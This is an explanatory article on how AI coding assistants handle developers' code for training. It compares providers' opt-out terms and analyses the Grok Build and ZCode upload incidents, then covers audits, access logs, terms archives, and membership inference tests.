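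Anthropic may still keep and use some data after a developer opts out of training. If its automated systems flag a session as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. It may also use sessions flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. It keeps feedback for five years, whatever the user's training setting.

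Users can easily trigger the feedback exception by accident. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation and may train on it. If Mara opted out but later gave a thumbs up to an answer in a conversation containing her function, Anthropic could train on that conversation. Claude Code's satisfaction survey looks much the same to a user, but answering it does not make the conversation available for training.

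### GitHub's change of April 2026

GitHub had also clearly told its customers that it did not use data from any Copilot plan for training, according to *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026) by the Japanese software company Classmethod.

On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that it would begin training on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ on 24 April unless users opted out. Anthropic had made its users choose before continuing, but GitHub did not, so anyone who missed the announcement would be included. GitHub defended the change partly by saying it "aligns with established industry practices", which by then included Anthropic's.

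Users who had already turned off GitHub's setting for collecting this data for "product improvements" stayed out of training without having to opt out again. But some users might have left the setting on because GitHub had ruled out training on the data at the time. GitHub now treated that earlier choice as permission to train.

GitHub's new rule exempts Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, sessions in enterprise-owned repositories, students, and members of paid organisations. For everyone else, the contract gives GitHub and its affiliates a licence to train on inputs and outputs until the user opts out. GitHub says the list of products covered may grow as its AI features develop.

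### The terms side by side

The other providers start from different defaults. JetBrains (2025) collects detailed code-related data by default only from people with non-commercial licences. According to Martisiute's *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026), Cursor asks new users to choose whether to opt out when they create an account. The opt-out is called Privacy Mode, and turning it on keeps code out of training.

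Grok Build is made by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXSI, which was called SpaceXAI in July 2026. During the early beta, the company kept users' data by default unless they had a zero-retention agreement, in which a provider promises not to store what customers send. It turned default retention off on 12 July, according to a statement quoted in Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026). SpaceXSI's *Security*, updated in October, describes a screen where the company asks users for permission to keep data to improve the product and model.

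Google's terms differ across its coding products. The consumer version of Gemini Code Assist stopped working on 18 June 2026, and Google directs its users to Antigravity (*Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*). The paid Standard and Enterprise editions remain, and Google does not train on their prompts or responses (*Gemini Code Assist Standard 和 Enterprise 如何使用您的数据*). For Gemini in Android Studio, Google keeps prompts and output for up to 18 months and may use them to develop its machine learning technologies. The table covers Antigravity, which is now the main option for individuals.

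| Product | Default for individuals | Exempt plans | What the switch covers | Retention | What continues after opting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Training on | Business, Enterprise; also students and members of paid organisations | Inputs, outputs, snippets and context, at GitHub and its affiliates | No period announced | Processing needed to run Copilot |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | User must choose; training allowed unless switched off | Team, Enterprise, API, government, education | Past and new sessions, for future training | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Training on feedback; safety models trained on flagged sessions |
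| OpenAI Codex | Training on | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, API | New tasks; full environments have a separate switch | No period in its training policy | Training on whole conversations that receive feedback |
| Google Antigravity | Collection on, accepted at installation | Access through Google Workspace or Google Cloud | "Enable Telemetry" covers interactions | No period in the terms; deletion by email request | Use of interactions already collected, until the user requests deletion |
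| Cursor | User chooses at sign-up | None by name; Privacy Mode is on by default for teams | Training by Cursor and by model companies | Zero at most model companies with Privacy Mode on; no period given with it off | Storage of sessions flagged for abuse |
| JetBrains editors | On for non-commercial licences, off for others | Organisations, unless an administrator opts in | One editor on one machine | 1 year | Training on data already collected, until it expires |
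| Grok Build (SpaceXSI) | Retention off; a screen asks for permission | Teams with zero retention | Retention of code data | None under zero retention; no period given for users who agree | None listed |

A short retention period does not rule out training, because a provider that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor has done, could train on a session and delete it the same day.

Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. Anthropic offers them to approved business customers but still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Axios reported in *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began holding user data from them for 30 days to support safety work. It did so even though several enterprise customers had zero-retention agreements. Keeping data for safety is different from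 training a coding model on it, but a company that chose an enterprise contract because nothing would remain on the server had to reconsider whether to use the new models.

### Finding the right switch

OpenAI's ordinary training opt-out, available in its privacy portal or ChatGPT's settings, does not change the separate Codex setting for full environments. A developer could therefore opt out of training on their conversations while still allowing it on the project around them.

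JetBrains does not link the setting to the user's account, so it applies to only one editor on one machine. If Mara uses three JetBrains editors on both a laptop and a desktop under a non-commercial licence, she has six settings to change. JetBrains says it notifies users about this when they add a machine, and that not linking the setting to an account protects their privacy. That is a reasonable motive, but having separate settings makes it harder to opt out completely.

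Cursor's Privacy Mode is a feature of the Cursor editor. On its help page, Cursor addresses whether the mode stops xAI from training on data from Grok Bot, an agent that can create files on a cloud computer, but doesn't give a yes or no. It says only that Grok Bot is a separate product "with its own data flows".

Google's Antigravity has caused the most confusion. A user complained in *Urgent* (2026) that Google's terms promise a setting to stop interactions from being used for machine learning, but the only switch they could find was called "Enable Telemetry". Developers usually take "telemetry" to mean crash and performance reports, so someone could leave it on to help Google fix faults without realising that it also governs source code and prompts.

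The switch is probably the training opt-out, though its label doesn't make this clear. Google's description, quoted in *Antigravity data training opt out*, lists improving "models that support Antigravity" as one use of the interactions it collects. A reply to j1251 in *Data privacy for commercial use*, apparently from Google staff, confirms that turning the switch off stops the collection. But in *How can I completely opt out of the use of my data*, a user who had to accept the data use during installation objected that a forum reply is not part of the terms. That objection has some force, because the terms are what bind Google.

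### Opting out after the session

Suppose Mara uses a coding assistant on 1 June and opts out on 1 July, and the provider starts training a new model on 1 August. Providers differ on whether they can still use the June session.

Anthropic's terms are the most helpful to the developer. Anthropic promises that once she turns the setting off, it won't use her previous or new sessions in future training. To keep that promise, it must be able to find her earlier sessions in its training data, which suggests that its de-identified copies retain some link to her account.

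JetBrains keeps the data it collects for a year and may train on it during that time, so it could still use the June data. It offers to remove data on request. OpenAI promises only that new conversations will stay out of training after an opt-out. Google may continue to use Antigravity interactions until the user emails to request their deletion. The user who posted *Urgent* had received only automated replies after five days, though that is a short wait for a company of Google's size.

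GitHub's wording is less clear. GitHub says in its account of the new terms that it stops collecting data "from that point forward", which suggests that it keeps what it already has. Its policy announcement excludes interaction data "from users who opt out", which could also cover their earlier sessions. Mara's June session might be in the August training set under the first reading, but should not be under the second.

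Opting out under any of these terms does not affect a model that the provider has already trained. Anthropic states that earlier data will remain in finished models and in training runs already under way, and JetBrains reserves the right to keep using a model after deleting the data it was trained on. So if Mara opts out on 2 August instead, she is too late to keep her earlier data out of the new model, even at Anthropic.

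Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it had accidentally included an old snapshot of its own codebase in the model's training data, which gave the model an advantage on Cursor's own benchmark. Cursor removed the snapshot from the data for future models, but released Grok 4.5 anyway and said that the exact effect was unclear. A provider could make a similar mistake with a customer's session, and the customer would be much less likely to hear about it.

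### Shared repositories and work accounts

Mara's opt-out covers only her own use. If her colleague Tomas opens the same private repository with training on, the assistant can still send `quillback_offset` to the provider from his account. She may not know which assistant he uses.

The risk grows quickly with the number of collaborators. If each of four people independently has a 10% chance of leaving training on, there is a 34% chance that at least one does. If each has a 50% chance, that rises to 94%. The true figure could be lower because members of a team often share the same settings, and someone with training on would still have to open the relevant file. Even so, a developer's own opt-out may not protect a repository she shares with several people on individual plans.

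A setting attached to the repository would solve much of this. GitHub already does something similar for enterprises by excluding sessions in enterprise-owned repositories, whatever plan the developer uses. Mara owns her repository personally, so it isn't protected this way. In *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, one user wanted a per-repository setting to keep work code private and share personal projects. JetBrains has said it is considering per-project settings.

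An employee can bypass an employer's contract against training by using a personal account, because Claude Code's terms depend on the account. If a developer opens the employer's project through the company's Team plan, commercial terms apply and Anthropic may not train on the session unless the company has agreed. If the developer then reaches the usage limit and signs in with a personal Pro account to finish the job, consumer terms apply to the same files. The employer may never learn of the switch.

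GitHub's exemption for enterprise repositories reduces this risk, provided GitHub can recognise where the code came from. It might not if Tomas pastes a function into a chat outside the project. Some institutions therefore set rules for the account as well as the code. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) approves Copilot for university code only through licences the university manages. Staff who want to use a personal plan must first turn training off and get written approval.

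An administrator can also make the choice for everyone. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrator join a programme that supplies Claude Code sessions for training, and JetBrains lets a company opt in on behalf of its employees, who then cannot change the setting. The employer usually has the better claim to decide about its own code, but an administrator could also share unpublished work that a contractor or visiting researcher brought into the project, without ever having seen it.

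### The dispute over defaults

Providers argue first that training on real use makes the tools better. GitHub's trials with Microsoft employees partly support this, although GitHub gave no figures. Everyone gets the improved model, including those who opt out, so if most people withheld their data, all users might end up with a worse assistant. Some users accept this reasoning, including one contributor to the Cursor discussion who had turned Privacy Mode off in the hope of improving later versions of Grok and Composer.

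The providers also say that developers lose little by opting out, and GitHub promises that they keep full use of its AI features. Businesses that need a firmer guarantee can buy a plan under which the provider agrees not to train on their data, so they do not have to rely on each developer to opt out.

Critics reply that companies using an opt-out default treat silence as consent. Users who never saw GitHub's announcement contribute data just as those who read it and agreed do. Wheeler notes that the spread of opt-out training has raised concerns about user agency, and GitHub's appeal to industry practice does little to answer them. If each company cites the others, the practice can spread without anyone asking users what they prefer.

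Some critics consider the design of these choices manipulative. The best evidence is the Antigravity installer and its telemetry switch, though careless labelling could equally explain them. Asking users outright is fairer, but they can still agree by mistake. Martisiute, who writes about privacy settings, reports accidentally allowing training when setting up Cursor.

Critics can also point out that GitHub and Anthropic reversed earlier promises. Neither company applied its new rules to old, inactive sessions without notice, so neither simply broke its promise about data it already held. But developers had formed habits based on the earlier terms. A developer might have let Copilot read a private project for a year because GitHub did not train on such data, and then had 30 days to notice the coming change.

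A change of owner can have a similar effect. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August 2026 (Verdict, 2026). Two months earlier, Penn's *Warning* (2026) had urged anyone using private data with Cursor on a non-enterprise plan to find another product and request deletion before the deal closed. Penn considered Cursor's privacy terms much stronger than Grok's but feared what the new owner might do. Cursor still promises not to train on code from users with Privacy Mode on, but it has used data from other users to train Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI.

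A provider's terms can change even without a sale. The monitoring service ConductAtlas recorded two changes to Cursor's data terms in 2026. In June, Cursor removed an older version of Privacy Mode and added a warning about data storage after abuse flags. In July, it removed the names of three companies that may temporarily receive users' inputs and outputs. ConductAtlas judged that the July change made no apparent difference to how Cursor handles data, but customers would have had to compare the versions to know that.

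Privacy depends only partly on price. According to Mistral's *Privacy*, the French AI company may train on conversations from the free plan of its assistant, Vibe, but by default does not train on those from paid plans. JetBrains collects data by default only from non-commercial users. Free users of both can opt out. At GitHub and Anthropic, the important distinction is between consumer and business contracts, so paying for Copilot Pro+ or Claude Max does not exempt anyone from the consumer rules.

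Zero retention depends more on the kind of customer. Anthropic offers it for Claude Code only on enterprise plans, organisation by organisation. After Grok Build was found to have uploaded users' files, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* criticised a company response under which only enterprise customers with zero retention were unaffected. Zero retention can also disable useful features. SpaceXSI's version removes stored files and discounted batch processing, among others, and the company advises most customers against it.

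Cursor seems to be the only one of the seven providers that has published a figure for how many users opt out. In May 2025, it said that 50% of its users had Privacy Mode on (Willison, 2025). A forum thread, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, quotes a figure of more than 50% from Cursor's security page.

Those figures cannot be carried over to Copilot, because Cursor asks people at sign-up and turns Privacy Mode on by default for teams, whereas GitHub's individual users have to find the setting themselves. But they do suggest that many developers would refuse if asked. Suppose that, of every 100 individual Copilot users, 50 would refuse but only 10 ever opt out. Then 40 would be contributing against their wishes, and GitHub could not tell them apart from the 50 who are happy to contribute.

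An opt-in default leaves out many willing people who never get round to agreeing. The code editor Zed promises in its terms that neither it nor its AI providers will train on customers' data unless the customer opts in. If Zed depends mainly on other companies' models, it loses less by forgoing this data than GitHub would. Still, a provider can ask willing contributors again later, whereas Mara cannot withdraw her function from a finished model. For most developers, though, being included by mistake would do little harm, because their code is ordinary or already public.

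## Network captures, certificates and other checks on the opt-out

A developer can check part of an opt-out without the provider's help, because her data has to leave her computer before anyone can train on it. In 2026, independent researchers examined two coding assistants this way and found that both packaged whole projects for upload, even with the training setting turned off.

### Recording what leaves the machine

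Coding assistants encrypt their traffic, so someone watching the network sees only how much data goes to which server. To read the content, a researcher runs a proxy, a program that sits between the assistant and the internet. She sets her computer to trust the proxy's security certificate, and the assistant then treats the proxy as the provider's server. The proxy decrypts each request, saves a copy, then re-encrypts the request and sends it on. Some programs accept only the provider's own certificate, which blocks this method.

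It helps to plant a unique marker in every file beforehand. If a marker appears in a recorded request, the text of that file has left the machine, and the server's reply shows whether the provider accepted it.

A network capture is much better evidence that an assistant sends something than that it doesn't, because it covers only one version of the program, on one account, during the tasks the researcher tried. The choice of tasks matters because an assistant may send nothing sensitive until it needs a password to finish a job. In Chaser Systems' *what data do coding agents send and where to*, one test task is to build a leaderboard using database credentials from a file in the project.

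A network capture can also miss uploads if it monitors only one process. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, cereblab (2026) describes first monitoring a single process, seeing less than 1 MB leave the machine and concluding that the large uploads had failed. A full capture showed that a separate process was handling them, and cereblab retracted the claim.

### What Grok Build uploaded

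In July 2026, cereblab tested version 0.2.93 of Grok Build with an ordinary consumer login. In one session, the agent ran in a repository of about 12 GB, filled with random data that it had no reason to read. Grok Build sent 192 KB to the model in five requests. Over a separate connection, it sent 5.10 GiB to storage, nearly half the repository, and was still uploading when cereblab stopped recording.

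Grok Build did not need the uploads to answer the prompt, whatever their purpose. The model could not have read the files, since the 192 KB it received is about 1/27,800 of what went to storage. The uploads also continued after the account had used up its free allowance and the model had stopped answering.

The volume alone does not show which files Grok Build uploaded, so cereblab ran a smaller test on a real project with 47 files. One file contained a marker, and cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open anything. Grok Build uploaded the project as a Git bundle, a single file that contains a repository and its history. When cereblab unpacked the recorded bundle, it found the marker and all four saved versions of the project. A test on a second, unrelated project gave the same result.

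If Mara had used this version, `quillback_offset` would have left her machine even if the agent had never opened the file. Any earlier version of it that she had saved in the repository's history and then deleted would have left too. Another user, commenting on the analysis as wetlink, found 339 queued uploads in the program's logs. One of those sessions covered the user's entire home directory.

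Grok Build also sent the contents of a password file it had read, without removing the passwords. The passwords were fake and did not look like real access keys, so the test does not rule out a filter for standard key formats.

Grok Build uploaded the bundle while the "Improve the model" setting was off. The company's server was still sending the program a setting that marked uploads as enabled. On 13 July, the same version stopped uploading, although cereblab had not installed an update. According to The Hacker News, six retests found no storage uploads, and the server was now sending an instruction that disabled them.

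Version 0.2.99 still contained the upload code, so the company could have switched uploads back on without changing anything on the user's machine. A network capture that shows no uploads one day is therefore weak evidence that there will be none the next day.

This behaviour seems unusual for coding agents. When cereblab compared other tools, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but reached a usage limit before finishing a realistic task. All of these tools still send the files they open.

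### The company's account

SpaceXAI, as the company was then called, said in a statement quoted by Willison that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." Elon Musk also wrote that users' privacy settings are "always respected", as The Pragmatic Engineer reported.

These statements conflict with the test if disabling upload means turning off "Improve the model", which is probably the setting most people would try. They could still be true of a different setting. In a follow-up comment, wetlink reported that one line in a configuration file blocked the repository upload even when other settings were configured to force it. Hardly anyone would have known to add that line before the analysis appeared.

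The company told consumers to use the `/privacy` command, which it said would turn off retention and delete data the program had already sent. In cereblab's test, the command changed what the company keeps but did not stop Grok Build from sending data. The "Improve the model" setting may also have worked as intended, since cereblab did not find that the company trained on any of the uploads.

Musk said that retaining some data helps with debugging. The Pragmatic Engineer replied that a project's history is no use for debugging but could help train a model. The files that wetlink found are consistent with either use. Grok Build was saving a copy of the project before and after each turn, which would help an engineer reproduce a failed session. Those copies would also make good training examples, because they pair a request with the change that followed.

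Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted", and the company said it was deleting all the coding data it had retained. In an update dated 14 July, cereblab noted that nobody had confirmed the deletion was complete. Axios listed several unknowns, including whether anyone had accessed the data and how customers could verify its deletion. Customers can't observe a deletion on someone else's server the way they can record an upload.

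### ZCode's encrypted snapshots

Two months later, a developer who writes as ferstar found a 313 MB encrypted file while clearing disk space. It belonged to ZCode, a coding agent from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. In *Inside ZCode*, ferstar (2026) explains that the file was a snapshot of a commercial project and that ZCode had tried and failed to upload it 564 times.

A proxy would have revealed much less here than it did with Grok Build, because ZCode encrypted each snapshot before sending it. It used a public key supplied by Z.ai's server, and the matching private key stayed with Z.ai, so neither ferstar nor the ZCode program could decrypt the snapshot. But ZCode had left an unencrypted list of the contents beside it, and ferstar worked out the rest from the program's code.

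The list covered 42,411 files. About 87% of the data by size came from the folder where Git keeps a project's history and cached copies of large files. ZCode had filters to leave out key files and anything over 1 MB, but 林 and 郑 report in *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪* that it did not apply them to this folder. A password that a developer had saved by mistake and later deleted would therefore have stayed in the snapshot.

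ZCode had two settings that seemed relevant. One, labelled "optimise experience", determined whether Z.ai could train on the data. The other, "repository snapshot indexing", determined whether Z.ai's server indexed a snapshot after receiving it. With both off, ZCode still made and uploaded snapshots. It made one before each prompt, as long as the user was logged in, and when ferstar deleted the waiting file, ZCode created another within half an hour.

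The 313 MB file never left ferstar's computer. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that a much smaller snapshot did, but it came from a public project (538 files, about 15 KB compressed). Other users found stronger evidence of successful uploads. The developer Feng Ruohang found at least one snapshot on his Mac that the server had marked as accepted. Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) describes another developer's records from 12 projects, with ten uploads that the server had confirmed.

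### Z.ai's explanation and the outside review

Z.ai apologised on 18 September, the day ferstar published the analysis. It attributed the problem to a feature that indexes a project so that users can restore earlier versions and generate a Repo Wiki, a guide to the code. Z.ai said that generating the guide could upload the repository and that the feature had been on by default at launch. It said it destroyed the uploaded data as soon as the guide was ready.

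This leaves some of the evidence unexplained. ZCode made snapshots before ordinary prompts, when nobody had asked for a guide. The history folder made up most of the snapshot, although according to Z.ai's documentation the guide does not use the project's history. 林 and 郑 also report that ZCode's release notes of 16 September listed an improvement to the memory use of "repository snapshot uploads", and that this entry later disappeared. Engineers are unlikely to have optimised uploads they didn't know about, so the uploads were probably a deliberate feature.

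This doesn't mean Z.ai wanted the data for training. 林 and 郑 point out that project histories and before-and-after snapshots are excellent training material, but a company collecting them for that purpose would hardly need hundreds of megabytes of cached files. They think an aggressive product decision and careless engineering fit the evidence better. I can see why, since the snapshot looks as though someone included everything to avoid deciding what was needed.

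For at least part of the outside review, Z.ai brought in the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and the security company NSFOCUS. According to Z.ai's statement in 凤凰网's *被质疑“偷传代码”后，智谱ZCode官宣开源* (2026), the academy found no data in the cloud storage that had received the snapshots. NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage and everything in it, and found nothing in the repaired version, 3.14.0, that could trigger a snapshot or send files out. Stan reports that ferstar also confirmed the removal of the upload code.

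Both reviews took place after Z.ai had finished its repairs, so they are good evidence about ZCode since then but weak evidence about what happened before. Empty storage cannot show whether anyone had already copied a file out of it. Z.ai says it never trained on the data, but neither reviewer's published finding covers training.

TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported on 24 September that the full audit reports were still undisclosed, as was any past access to or decryption of the snapshots. Z.ai had promised to publish a code security audit every month, according to 钛媒体's *智谱回应数据隐私争议*. Li's *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap* (2026) reports that the company was also preparing a zero-retention option for its model platform.

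### Training, retention and transmission

Both products gave users a setting that limited training, which they could easily have mistaken for one that kept their code on their own machines. Training, retention and transmission had separate controls, and users did not have access to all of them.

| What the control limits | Grok Build, July 2026 | ZCode before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "Improve the model" | "Optimise experience" |
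| Retention | The `/privacy` command, or a zero-retention agreement | No user setting reported; Z.ai says it destroyed uploads after use |
| Transmission of the whole project | An instruction from the company's server, or a line in a configuration file | Z.ai's server, which issued or withheld permission to upload |

Blocking transmission also prevents retention and training, because the provider never receives the data. Blocking training does neither of the other two things.

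This limits what a capture can reveal about a training opt-out. If a provider receives every session and removes the opted-out ones only when it assembles a training set, Mara's traffic will look the same with the setting on or off, so she can't tell from the capture whether the provider is keeping its promise.

A developer cannot block transmission completely unless she runs a model on her own machine. SpaceXAI says people can now run Grok Build that way.

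### Published client code

Both companies responded by publishing the code of the program that runs on the user's machine. Anyone can now check the capture step in the chain from Mara to Jonas by reading the code to see which files the program can collect and where it can send them.

Published code would have made the uploads much easier to find, but it is less useful for investigating them afterwards. SpaceXAI released Grok Build's code in a single commit, without the development history, and Z.ai released ZCode with only two commits, so outsiders cannot see when the companies added the uploads or what reasons their engineers gave. Willison found remnants of the upload code in Grok Build, including a function that now always returns an error.

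Another check is whether the program people install comes from the published code. An outsider can test this by building the program from that code and comparing the result with the official file, but the two will be identical only if the company has set up its build process for this. The published version of Grok Build was in poor shape for any kind of outside check. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes an engineer who found that its test suite did not compile, with more than 190 errors.

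Even a perfect match would not show whether the server allows uploads. Grok Build's uploads depended on a server setting, and ZCode requested permission from the server each time. A reader of the code can tell that an upload is possible but needs a network capture to find out whether it happens.

### Security certificates

Companies often answer questions about data handling by pointing to a SOC 2 report, which follows a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and lists its controls, the procedures and technical measures it relies on. An independent accounting firm then tests those controls against the institute's criteria. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

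A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The auditors interview staff, inspect settings and check samples of records. They might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check that each lost access on time.

A security audit mostly concerns how the provider keeps data. A good report suggests that an intruder or a curious employee is less likely to read a developer's session. Auditors don't normally examine the training set, because they test the controls on the company's list, which may not include any about training.

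A provider could add such a control, for instance that its software filters out every session from accounts with training off. The auditors could then read the filter's code and trace some opted-out sessions through it. Of these methods, this would most directly check which sessions are selected for training, though sampling could still miss rare failures. If the filter let through 1% of opted-out sessions, a random sample of 25 would miss all of those failures about 78% of the time (0.99 to the 25th power).

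Customers usually receive the full report only under a confidentiality agreement, so an individual subscriber may see only a badge on a website. The badge does not show which categories the company chose or whether any control concerned training. ISO 27001, another common certificate, confirms that a company has a system for managing information security, but it also does not show whether any control concerned training.

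林 and 郑 doubt that auditing coding agents can soon work as well as auditing company accounts. Financial auditors examine records that the law requires companies to keep, but 林 and 郑 know of no rule that requires a record of what left a user's computer. Agents also change quickly, so an annual report on Grok Build could have been out of date as soon as somebody changed the server setting.

Their own proposals are more modest. They suggest that providers publish a list of the servers an agent contacts and the types of data it sends, so that anyone capturing network traffic can spot what should not be there. They also want the agent to keep a readable log on the user's machine. ferstar could have learned about the snapshots from such a log without reverse-engineering the program.

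### Access logs

A provider's access logs record who opened stored data and when. Google Cloud, for example, offers some customers a log of its staff's access to their content. If a provider shared such a log with Mara, she could learn whether an employee had looked at her session.

An access log covers the period when the provider keeps the data. It could also provide some evidence about which sessions were selected for training, because an automated process has to read a session before adding it to a training set. But a log designed to show access by staff may leave out automated processes, or record only that a program read a million files. If someone copies the data elsewhere, the original log doesn't track later access to the copy.

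ZCode's unusual encryption could have made a log more informative, because nobody could train on a snapshot without first decrypting it with Z.ai's private key. A complete log of the key's use would show the maximum number of snapshots Z.ai could have trained on. Decrypting 40 snapshots and generating 40 guides would fit Z.ai's explanation much better than decrypting 40,000. Z.ai would still have to show that the log was complete, since it could edit its own log.

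### Archives of terms

Providers can also change their promises without making the change easy to see. Open Terms Archive, a public project, regularly downloads the terms and privacy policies of online services, extracts the text and saves each new version in a public repository, so anyone can compare two versions line by line. ConductAtlas, which recorded the changes to Cursor's terms, does similar monitoring.

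An archive of the provider's terms shows what the provider promised, but not what happened at any step in the chain. If Mara suspects a leak a year after her session, she can still use the archive to look up the terms that applied on the day of the session, without relying on the provider's current page. Researchers can also check whether a company changed its terms before or after it began collecting something.

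But the archive has to track the right document. It would not record a change to a server setting and would probably miss a forum reply explaining what a switch does. The ZCode entry about snapshot uploads was in the release notes, which an archive of legal terms would not normally save.

Even someone who read every version of ZCode's privacy policy would have had no reason to suspect the uploads. Novaknown notes that the policy described text, files and code that users submitted in conversations, but did not explicitly mention uploads of a packaged project history.

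### Can an outsider see what entered a training run?

None of these checks lets an outsider see which sessions a provider trained on. Even the apparent exceptions don't show this for code that has already reached the provider.

The best check is evidence that the code never left the developer's computer. If Mara had a complete record of everything her computer sent, and her function was not in it, she could be confident that no provider had trained on a copy from her machine, even without seeing the training set. But the record would have to cover every session and be readable throughout, and it would not show what Tomas's computer sent.

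An auditor with access to the training pipeline could see what went in. Mara would then rely on the auditor's account instead of the provider's, which is an improvement if the auditor is independent and publishes the scope of the work. Providers also sometimes disclose what they trained on, as OpenAI did with the 53 images and Cursor did with its own codebase. The public didn't learn about the training from a network capture or a certificate in either case.

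A provider could let everyone search its training data, as some research groups do, but if the data included customers' sessions, this would publish the code those customers wanted to protect. The provider could instead publish a fingerprint of each session, a short string computed from the text, and Mara could check whether her own session's fingerprint was on the list. However, removing her name from the file would completely change an ordinary fingerprint, and a provider that wanted to hide a session could leave its fingerprint off the list.

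An outsider who wants evidence about training itself therefore has to look for traces of the data in the finished model.

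## Statistical tests of whether a model was trained on particular data

Training makes a model give slightly higher probabilities to its training text, even if the model never reproduces that text. Membership inference is a statistical test that uses this difference to judge whether a given example was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that such tests could work on models built with Google's and Amazon's machine learning services.

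With a reliable test, Mara could find out whether the provider had used her session for training. If she had opted out, a positive result would suggest that the provider had broken its promise, even if no prompt could make the model produce her function.

### From a loss threshold to thousands of models

The simplest test uses the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For each token, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, then averages over the text. The loss is 0.01 if every token had a probability of 99%, and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 50%. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the tester picks a threshold and classifies any text with a loss below it as part of the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses this method as its introductory example.

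Loss alone is an unreliable sign of training because some texts are easier to predict than others. A common licence notice has a low loss in almost any model, while Mara's function might have a high loss even after training, because ordinary code doesn't help a model predict 0.73194. Better tests therefore compare the tested model with a reference model that is as similar as possible but has not trained on the text. If the text is much more probable under the tested model than under the reference model, training on it is a likely reason.

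The likelihood ratio attack uses many reference models. The tester trains some with the text and some without it, records the loss in each, and fits a bell curve to each group. The score is

probability of the observed loss if trained with the text ÷ probability of the observed loss if trained without it.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* to find out how well this works on language models. The largest had about a billion weights, and each attack used 128 reference models. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

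When the models made one pass through a training set of the usual size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The test worked better after more passes. For one small model, two passes through half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass through all of it. Even the most confident results were often wrong. In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts had not been in the training set.

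The texts behind the 713 correct results were still hard to extract. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one. So Mara could be right that a provider trained on her session and still have little reason to fear that Jonas would receive her function.

### One document or many

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner test on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its initial training, before any fine-tuning, with new documents inserted. They drew these documents from 7,814 matched pairs, using a coin flip to decide which document in each pair to insert. The institute's released model was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions, so it was a nearly perfect reference.

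Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. That would roughly double the probability of a 30-token function (1.022 to the 30th power is about 1.9), so a one-in-a-billion output would become two in a billion. A change this small is hard to detect in one document. The table gives the share of training documents that each test identified with its threshold set to flag 1% of documents the model had not trained on.

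| Test | Trained documents caught |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2, one exposure, no reference model | At most 1.6% |
| OLMo 2, one exposure, nearly perfect reference | 3.8% |
| The same, adjusted for random variation within each document | 8.8% |
| OLMo 2, scientific papers inserted eight times, nearly perfect reference | 79% |
| A fine-tuned model, on one dataset | 19.8% |

The last row comes from *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), whose method averaged an AUC of 0.826 across six datasets. Du and colleagues report that membership tests also work on the preference data used to tune a model. Sessions that a provider uses for fine-tuning should therefore be easier to detect than text from the initial training.

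Even a 1% false-positive rate is high if trained documents are rare. If a tester checks 100,000 documents and the model trained on 200 of them, a test that detects 3.8% of trained documents at that rate would flag about eight trained documents and 998 untrained ones. More than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives.

Combining results across documents quickly strengthens the evidence, though. In 85% of the pairs in Banaei and colleagues' main comparison, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. A test with a 5% false-positive rate needed 13 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the training, or 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier version of the model.

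### Why most tests cannot prove training

The researchers in these experiments knew what their models had trained on, so they could count the false positives. Mara cannot do this for a commercial model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that most membership tests cannot serve as proof without that count.

To accuse a provider convincingly, Mara would have to show that her result would be very unlikely if the provider had not trained on her session. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without that session. She could find out by retraining the model many times without it, but she doesn't have the rest of the training data or the money.

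Testers have tried to get around this by measuring false positives on other texts. They often use texts written after the model's training data ended, which the model cannot have seen. But newer texts mention newer events, so they differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training. On several published benchmarks, software that never used the model separated the two groups better than the membership tests did.

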